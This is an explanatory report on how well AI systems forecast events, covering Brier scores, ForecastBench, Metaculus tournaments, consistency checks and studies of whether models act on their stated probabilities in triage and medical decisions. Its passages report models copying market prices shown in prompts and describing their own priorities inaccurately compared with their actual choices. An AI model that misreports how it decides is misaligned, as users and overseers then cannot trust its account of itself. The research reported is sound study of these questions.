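In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the example of whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. An agent that books flights can look up how often a route runs late, but no similar record can settle this question. The answer depends partly on chance and partly on facts that better-informed people may already know, such as how far private talks have got. A language model can't have memorised the answer in training, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

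### The Brier score

The Brier score can be used for events as well as factual answers, and is the average squared difference between each probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides real forecasts from two sources. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and Good Judgment sells their forecasts. Polymarket is a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The table shows the probability each source gave to the eventual winner.

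| Senate race | Superforecasters | Brier score | Polymarket | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Kansas | 55% | 0.203 | 53% | 0.221 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Average | | 0.120 | | 0.169 |

The superforecasters look better on these four races than on the full set of 16. Over all 16, the scores were 0.086 and 0.101, assuming that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished.

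Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster states f. The average Brier score is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = (f − p)² + p × (1 − p).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when f = p, so a forecaster gets the best average score by being honest. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that scoring by the plain difference between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration instead. The next table shows both averages for an event with a 70% probability.

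| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Even if 70% is the correct probability, the event won't happen three times in ten, and a forecaster who said 60% then gets the better Brier score. Over many such questions, the forecaster who said 70% leads by an average of only 0.01 per question, while chance typically shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The lead would reach twice its standard error only after more than 300 independent questions.

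### How ForecastBench works

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a live test that compares AI systems with people. The test issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their average over the past year. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally.

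Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so raw scores would favour whoever got the easy ones. For market questions, the organisers subtract the Brier score of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's score. Dominus (2026) works through the superforecasters' result in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data. On 57 market questions, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Subtracting that margin from 0.0769, the average difficulty of all market questions, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596. If the market had scored 0.07 on the questions they answered, the same 0.0830 would have counted as worse than the market. For data questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together.

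The leaderboard then converts the result to the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. Kučinskas and colleagues state that the index also rewards honesty, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe. This is close to true over hundreds of questions but false for a single question, where the index is 100 minus the gap in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome.

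ForecastBench compares models with the median forecasts of the public and of 39 superforecasters. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, so how they compare with newer systems depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that they worked under severe time pressure and without the teams that usually improve their forecasts.

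### Scores in autumn 2026

| Brier Index | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 2.7 |
| September 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

The first row is converted from Brier scores that Bastani and colleagues reported, and the last comes from Harford. The superforecasters' index fell although their forecasts never changed. Dominus attributes a similar fall on market questions to the addition of harder ones, which lower everyone's index, so the gap within each row is more informative than the change in either column. GPT-4 from 2023 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025.

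In September the public scored 62.8, and ordinary models without special tuning scored just over 61. The leading systems are more elaborate. One from Cassi AI breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind the leading systems.

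In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. This does not show that they are equal, and the institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its staff had also extended past trends to forecast the date of parity, giving November 2026 in one post and May 2027 in a later one. Progress was faster than the second estimate suggested, though within its margin of error.

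### What a market price in the prompt is worth

Entrants in the ForecastBench tournament see a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied that price. Its 122 forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and 26 matched them exactly.

Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed market price unchanged would score 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, they typically scored 68.1, still lower than if they had copied it.

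Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the entrants were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so some of the 442 may have matched the older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. Each beat it when tested alone, without that correction, which is reasonable evidence because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

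### A tournament against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest in which professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question could mean that the bots gave the outcome 57% and the professionals 70%.

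| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been better. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so adding more bots did not help.

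*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, and that AI agents held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents.

### Making money from contradictory forecasts

Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely than another event that implies it. Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts follow these rules before the outcome is known.

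Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use the example of a candidate's winning margin. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. It should then be willing to sell for $0.40 a ticket that pays $1 if the margin is at least 1%, and to buy for $0.50 a ticket that pays $1 if the margin is at least 5%. A trader who takes both deals collects $0.10 from the model, which loses at least that much whatever the result. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, the two payouts cancel. If the candidate loses or wins by less than 1%, neither ticket pays. If the margin is at least 1% but less than 5%, the model owes the trader another $1.

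*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure, the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market whose opening prices are the model's forecasts. A set of forecasts fails if it allows at least about as much profit as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Contradictions near 0% or 100% are penalized more heavily. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total of 100% by ten points, but they allow more than five times the profit.

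OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, from 2024, failed often on questions taken from forecasting sites.

| Check | Share failed |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% |
| An event is no likelier than one it implies | 27% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 41% |

Later models can be more consistent. In the election study described earlier, GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. But Yuan and colleagues still found contradictions in GPT-5.1's forecasts for related questions.

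### Are coherent forecasts more accurate?

Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, those with fewer contradictions in their forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was strongest for the check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the check on an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

However, removing the contradictions did not reliably make GPT-4o-mini more accurate. Forecasts can also be coherent without containing any information about the question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that passes every check by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes and 2/3 to each one not happening.

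A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% probability and its opposite 50%. The smallest adjustment that makes them add up to 100% changes them to 60% and 40%. If the true probabilities are 70% and 30%, this improves the second forecast but makes the first one worse.

Yuan and colleagues therefore used the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which to trust. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event or a larger winning margin, and GPT-5.1 answered each one using web search. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning together and revised the forecasts. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

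| Method | Brier score | Contradictions in totals | Contradictions in nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Combining ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest coherent adjustment | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7%. The reasoning seems to contain information that the probabilities lack about which forecast is better supported.

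### Training on resolved questions

The Qwen model learned from ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known. Its forecast is the token probability of "yes" relative to "no". Such probabilities were usually far too extreme in the coin-flip experiments, but here the training applies a Brier-score penalty directly to them. It also penalises contradictions and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

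Single outcomes are noisy training signals, like the correct answers in the flight task. If an event with a 70% probability doesn't happen, the Brier penalty pushes a correct forecast down, and such pushes balance out only over many questions. The penalty for departing from the original forecasts probably also helps, because it limits the influence of a few surprising outcomes.

The training questions also have to resolve before the test questions are released. Yuan and colleagues trained only on questions that resolved before 1 March 2026 and tested on questions released from 10 May to 5 July. If a training question had resolved during the test period, its outcome could have given away the answer to a related test question.

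### When the answer leaks into a test

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often run back-tests, in which a model forecasts something that has already happened. This works only if the model has no access to the outcome. The outcome can leak if the training data is more recent than the researchers think, or if a web search returns an article published after the event. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.15, and a leak lets it answer one question in ten perfectly. Its score falls to 0.135, a 10% improvement, about as large as the one Yuan and colleagues achieved by training.

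They restricted searches to news published before each question's release and used test questions from after both models' training. A faulty date filter could still have let answers through, but those answers would also have helped the original GPT-5.1 forecasts, so they are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues generated some of their questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened, so "yes" would usually have been correct. They had a model change key details to produce more questions whose answer was "no".

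Even without leaks, a back-test can favour a model with more recent training data, because that model knows more about the situation just before the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that sorting the questions by date still fails to reproduce the task of predicting events further ahead. ForecastBench avoids back-tests by accepting forecasts only for unresolved questions.

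### Do models avoid extreme probabilities?

On factual questions, models often state confidence that is too high. For forecasts, the evidence doesn't clearly show whether their confidence is too high or too low. Yuan and colleagues tried Platt scaling, a standard correction that uses past results to move all probabilities either towards 0% and 100% or towards the middle. If GPT-5.1's probabilities had consistently been too extreme or too close to the middle, this should have helped. It made the Brier score 1.7% worse, so any such tendency was probably small or varied between questions.

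Extreme forecasts are often appropriate. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a true probability of 2%, a forecaster who never goes below 10% has an expected Brier score 0.08² = 0.0064 worse than one who says 2%, while a forecaster who says 0% does only 0.0004 worse. The Brier score therefore barely penalises treating a 2% risk as impossible, although the difference could matter a great deal to an insurer.

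Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI then solved one of these famous mathematics problems. That surprise alone proves little, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. The repeated underestimates are stronger evidence that the forecasts are too low, but they are not independent, because one wrong assumption about the pace of progress could have caused many of them.

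### Forecasts compared with facts about the past

The cleanest comparison would be to ask a model the same question before and after the event. After the event, the question has one right answer, and a model that finds it can score 100 on the Brier Index. Before the event, even perfect reasoning from all the available evidence leaves the chance term, p × (1 − p). If every event had a true probability of either 20% or 80%, the best possible average Brier score would be 0.16, or an index of 60. Harford notes that today's scores near 69 are closer to guessing than to perfection, but nobody knows how much closer to 100 a better forecaster could get.

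Knowing more about the past helps models forecast only to a degree. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, models that made more errors on MMLU, a general academic test, also tended to forecast worse, but the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.55. The study covered few models, and differences in the age of their training data may have weakened the correlations.

Forecasts about hypothetical situations, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, seem to be harder still. According to Alexander, a test in about late 2025 found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was behind the best human forecasters on these questions. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, because choosing between two policies requires a probability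 for what would happen under each.

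## Acting on a stated probability

A 27-year-old university student has passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. Suppose the university asks a language model how likely the student is to drop out and whether to offer academic support. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the probability of dropout is above 9.1%. The outcome is uncertain, but once the model has stated a probability, the choice of action is deterministic. The model should recommend support whether it states 10% or 60%.

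### Changing the stakes but not the evidence

In October 2026, Yamin and colleagues used cases like this to measure two errors. Suppose a model states 60% when the prompt contains only the facts about the student. In the first error, the model states 80% when the prompt also mentions the costs, although the costs are not evidence about the student. In the second, it still states 60% but withholds support. The model can make the first error and still act correctly, since both 60% and 80% are above 9.1%.

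The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They first asked each model for a probability five times, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts and the costs, and asked it to state a probability again and choose an action. They used five pairs of costs, which set the threshold at 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% and 90.9%.

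Each decision also came in eight framings with the same threshold. In the student's case, one framing was insurance that costs 100 and pays 1,100 if the student drops out. Another was a bet that wins 1,000 or loses 100, and a third was a choice between a sure fee of 100 and a fee of 1,100 payable only after a dropout. The most abstract framings gave only a ratio, such as one mistake being ten times as bad as the other. These choices are equivalent only for a risk-neutral decision-maker. A cautious person could buy the insurance at a risk of 8% and decline the bet at 10% without contradiction.

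The six models were small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. When they had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had stated in the same response, and larger models did little better. Caution about gambles could explain some of these contradictions, but probably not this many. Asking the models to work step by step reduced the rate to between 5% and 8% for the three best models, while the other three still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases.

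Mentioning the costs also changed the probabilities the models stated. When the models answered immediately, the shifts were 16 to 24 percentage points after removing the variation expected from sampling. A shift that large can easily move a probability across a threshold.

### Training models to follow their own probabilities

The researchers then trained each model on its own probabilities. The target response gave the average probability the model had stated before seeing any costs, followed by the action that probability called for. One version used only this short answer, and another included the reasoning and the calculation. The targets did not use the real outcomes, so a model that gave the failing student a 5% risk and withheld support would score perfectly. The training could therefore make a model more coherent, but it could not directly make its forecasts more accurate.

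Training on short answers reduced contradictory decisions in every model. The improvement carried over to five subjects excluded from training, where the error rate was at most three percentage points higher for five of the six models and lower for the sixth. It carried over less well to new framings. When training had included no similar framing, the models still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions.

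Including the calculation worked better on familiar framings, where the three best models chose wrongly less than 2% of the time. But on new kinds of framing, three of the six trained models did worse than their untrained versions did with step-by-step prompts. These three had apparently learned to calculate from particular layouts of costs and payoffs, and had trouble finding the same quantities in a new layout.

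The stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern. After training on short answers, the excess shift fell to between 2 and 12 percentage points. New framings raised it by at most 2 points, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. A developer who trains a model to assess loans should therefore recheck its probabilities before using it for hospital patients, and recheck its choices before presenting loans as insurance.

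### Noticing that a cost is missing

Users often leave out the loss from one of the possible errors. Yamin and colleagues imitated this by replacing a loss with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. For example, the student's prompt might give the loss from a missed dropout but replace the loss from needless support with a sentence saying that support takes about 45 minutes. Half of the prompts gave both losses, and the rest lacked one or both. The model had to report a probability, identify what was missing and choose an action only if the prompt gave both losses.

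The untrained models identified the situation correctly in only 11% to 43% of cases when they answered immediately. Always answering that both costs were present would have scored 50%. Step-by-step prompts and worked examples helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the other five reached at least 93%.

The trained models were worse at making the decision. When both costs were present, they chose the wrong action for their stated probability in 12% to 27% of cases. The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first checked for missing costs and passed on only the complete cases, and the second, trained only on complete cases, made the decision. This combination was the most accurate for five of the six base models, with 88% to 99% of responses fully correct.

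The scoring rule is stricter than good advice requires. Suppose the model puts the student's risk of dropping out at 95%. Support is then the better choice unless needless support costs more than 19,000, or 19 times the loss from a missed dropout, which is hard to believe for a 45-minute meeting. A human adviser would offer support without waiting for the exact figure, but a model that did so would be scored as wrong. Asking for the missing cost is most useful when plausible values would lead to different actions.

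### Information that the stated probability leaves out

In many real conversations, nobody tells the model how bad each kind of mistake would be, so researchers can't compute the right action. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a 2025 study by Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, compared models' confidence on standalone questions with their behaviour in interactive tasks and concluded that the two do not align. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, from February 2026, tests for a mismatch without assuming anything about how bad the mistakes would be. It checks whether a model's action helps predict the outcome once its stated probability is taken into account.

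Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The probability is perfectly calibrated. But the model then diagnoses heart disease in only 40 of the patients. Of those 40, 18 have the disease (45%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%). The model must have used information about the patients that was not reflected in the 30% it stated.

The study covered four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models stated a probability in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the statistical test, and recalibrating the probabilities did not help.

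To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error.

| Model | Average of four problems | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
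| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

The averages for the three strongest models are small, but the results differ widely between problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the action added a great deal of information about heart disease and almost none about diabetes. Anyone relying on a model's stated probabilities should therefore test them on the particular problem.

A second test checked whether choices moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with a weaker version of the rule, and only Llama's choices about fever broke it. A model that stated random probabilities and chose random actions would pass the first test despite having no coherent view, because its actions would add no information about the patient.

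The models' stated probabilities were also often inconsistent with each other. They violated the martingale property, under which a patient's current risk should equal the average risk across the possible results of a further examination. The models whose actions best fitted their probabilities were not reliably better at satisfying this property.

### Working out the costs from the choices

If a model refers every patient with a stated risk above 20% and nobody below it, its choices imply that missing an illness is four times as bad as a needless referral. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the same four models and medical problems. They searched for the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's choices, given its stated probabilities.

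The table shows how often the model chose the action that the costs and probabilities implied. The first column uses the costs each model reported when asked. The other columns use costs inferred from the model's choices.

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Inferred, with costs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 77% |
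| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 77% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities usually overstated how much more weight their decisions gave to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding a false alarm. Asking a model about its priorities is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave.

Repeating the models' own probabilities in the prompt added no new facts about the patient, but it made their choices much more consistent and made them defer less often. GPT-5's score of 100% means that one set of costs explained all its choices. It doesn't show that those costs were right, since a model that always deferred would also score 100%.

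Stating the desired costs usually moved the inferred costs in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the inferred costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. This fits earlier results from Barkan and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, which together suggested that models can choose consistently at fixed stakes without adjusting properly when the stakes change.

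### Costs in emergency triage

Newer models respond more reliably when told how bad each kind of error would be. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied whether models send patients to an emergency department. They reused written cases from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues earlier in 2026. That study had found that the consumer service ChatGPT Health recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of other patients to an emergency department.

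These figures could mean that the service failed to detect serious illness, or that it detected the risk but its threshold for acting was too high. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, so the researchers prompted that model and several newer ones for probabilities. With high reasoning, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all ranked the patients well by risk, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. Most of the missed emergencies therefore seem to come from how the service chose an action, rather than from a failure to detect the risk.

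The researchers next told the models in ordinary language how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary referral. At ratios of 5 or 10 to 1, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly half, without more unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally have increased those too, so the result suggests that the model had originally used its own risk estimates poorly, in addition to any problem with a high threshold. The researchers note that the service had caught fewer emergencies than those estimates would have allowed.

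The researchers had no access to the original service or its instructions, so they can't say exactly why it failed. The evidence on emergencies is also weaker than it looks, because the 64 clear emergencies appear to be only four written cases, each in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's sex and race.

How closely models followed a stated ratio depended on the model and how much it reasoned. GPT-5.4 followed the ratio even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models needed reasoning to follow it; without reasoning, their choices hardly changed with the ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted their choices in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was 100 to 1 or 1 to 10.

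When the prompt didn't specify how serious each kind of mistake would be, the inferred priorities differed between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. A hospital that switched models or changed the reasoning setting could therefore send more or fewer patients to the emergency department without anyone deciding to. The researchers recommend that a system ask for the user's priorities or use an openly stated safety-first default.

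Most of the models' probabilities were miscalibrated. A hospital could compensate by using a sample of cases its doctors have reviewed to adjust the threshold, as in the earlier fraud example. It would have to repeat this if the relationship between the model's probabilities and the actual rate of emergencies changed.

### Sixteen answers about the same case

The studies so far treat one stated probability as the model's belief. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder instead inferred a belief from many answers and checked whether it predicted the rest. They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

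- **Kidney screening.** The model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details, and decides whether to test for chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, the players try to identify the secret werewolves among them. The model reads the transcript of a game between other language models and decides whether to vote a player out.
- **Social science.** The model reads the two versions of a survey experiment and predicts which one produced the higher average result.

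For each case, the models gave 16 answers. Three were judgments of probability: a number, a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One was made with no stated threshold, and the other 12 used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, expressed as a direct rule, a ratio of costs or a bet.

The researchers assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers. For each kind of decision, they fitted the formula

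log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose α is 2.2 and β is 2. The model then acts half the time when z is 25% and 90% of the time when z is 50%. A larger β makes the switch from holding back to acting sharper. If the prompt had told this model to act above 33.3%, its actual switching point of 25% would be too low.

They then used the three probability judgments to infer the hidden number z and predict the 13 decisions, and used the decisions to predict the judgments. Concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models. As with AUROC, guessing scores 0.5. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible formula did not improve the predictions.

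For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that came from using all the other answers combined. The predictions also worked for a framing and a subject that the researchers left out when fitting the formula. Such predictions would be hard to make if the models had a separate habit for every kind of question. Weaker models were much less predictable, especially in new settings.

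### Different framings and different runs

The strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched from holding back to acting at a probability close to the threshold in the instructions under every framing. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B switched further from the threshold, and their switching points depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule. This could reflect caution about betting or a failure to work out the threshold from the payoffs.

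A model that gives an event a 60% probability and refuses a favourable bet on it may still rank cases consistently. Its bets may depend on the same hidden number as its stated probabilities, but with the wrong threshold for accepting a bet. A user could then correct the threshold, but this would not help if the bets were unrelated to the probabilities.

The researchers also found that a model can reach different conclusions about the same case in different runs. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case.

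This may explain some of the mismatches in the February study, which asked for probabilities and actions in separate conversations. If a model estimates 20% in one conversation and 40% in another, its action in the second may fit the 40% but look inconsistent with the 20%. The action would also add information about the patient, because it reflects a second attempt at judging the same case. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from all 16 answers and found that, given this belief, actions added little further information about the outcome in capable models. However, their check is easier to pass because the inferred belief is already based partly on the action.

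### Whether these are beliefs

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. On this view, the results are direct evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about the kinds of question in the study. Others think belief also requires a particular kind of internal state or understanding. Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle this and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

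A simpler process could also produce the pattern. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so a model could write down a rough probability each time, compare it with the threshold and answer accordingly. The 16 answers would then agree because the model repeated a similar calculation, even if it held no lasting opinion about the patient. Whether such a repeatable calculation counts as a belief depends partly on how "belief" is defined.

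Either way, someone relying on a model can use its stated probability as a guide to what it will do in similar decisions. The probability may still be inaccurate, since a model can be consistently wrong about who the werewolf is. Single yes-or-no questions also do not show whether the model would stay as consistent through a long task in which it acts many times.

### A maze without chance

Models also fail to act on available information when nothing is uncertain. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to move through a small maze, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze at every step, and every permitted move worked.

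The researchers trained probes to read the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. The probes always correctly detected whether the model held the key and whether the door was open. They placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time, but on the exact square only 35% of the time. Yet the model often chose poor moves when it had to answer immediately. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it.

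The researchers measured the gap between information and action by estimating the value that the model's choices implied for each position, then comparing each move with the best one given the position that the probes found. Reasoning cut the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27. The probes located the model less precisely after reasoning, so the better moves did not come from a clearer record of where it was. The estimated values are rough, since they predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

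This resembles the results on stated probabilities, where reasoning and explicit numbers in the prompt also made models' actions more consistent with the available information. It suggests that part of the difficulty in uncertain tasks is unrelated to probability. A model may have the information it needs for a decision but not use it when it answers immediately.

### From DeLLMa to stated costs

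In 2024, Liu, Fu and colleagues, in *DeLLMa*, dealt with this problem by taking the final decision away from the model. Their method has four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, such as the weather or demand, and a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program turns the ratings into probabilities.
3. It ranks combinations of an action and a possible future by how well they serve the user's goal. A statistical model turns the rankings into utilities.
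4. A program averages the utilities of each action over many sampled futures and picks the action with the highest average.

Suppose a farmer can plant avocados, worth 10 in a wet year and 2 in a drought, or grapes, worth 7 in a wet year and 6 in a drought. If the probability of drought is 40%, avocados average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and grapes average 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6. At 50%, avocados average 6.0 and grapes 6.5, so grapes become the better choice. Because each step is written down, the farmer can see which estimate determined the choice and correct it.

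The researchers tested DeLLMa on choosing which fruit to plant and which stock to hold for a month. It picked the best fruit in 73% of problems and the best stock in 64%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with a plain prompt, picked the best fruit in 33% and the best stock in 35%.

These test scores are weaker evidence about decisions under uncertainty than they appear. The 120 fruit problems covered every possible set of two or more fruits from the same seven, and the correct answer was whichever fruit in the set earned the most the following year. One correct ranking of the seven fruits would therefore solve all 120. The stock problems likewise used seven stocks and a single month. Scoring answers by the results of one period also penalises sensible choices that turn out unlucky.

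The probabilities also seem to have contributed little. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, its accuracy on the fruit problems fell only from 60% to 58%, though Claude 3's fell from 41% to 33%. For GPT-4, most of the benefit probably came from having to compare the actions in specific imagined futures.

No single method has replaced DeLLMa. Deng and colleagues point out that DeLLMa gets no feedback from its environment, while their planner PlanU adjusts its estimates after each trial. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) keeps expected utility but leaves the whole calculation to the model. The user supplies a formula for what an answer is worth, such as a film's expected rating multiplied by the chance that it suits children. The model then estimates each part and looks for the answer with the highest value. This works only if the formula breaks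 down into parts that the model can estimate separately.

For choices between two actions, the triage results suggest that capable reasoning models often need only a plain description of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Small models can learn the procedure through training. A program can instead compare the model's stated probability with the threshold, as Wang and colleagues did for decisions about when to answer. But a model's action sometimes reflects information that its stated probability leaves out, as with heart disease in the February study, and the program would then discard that information.
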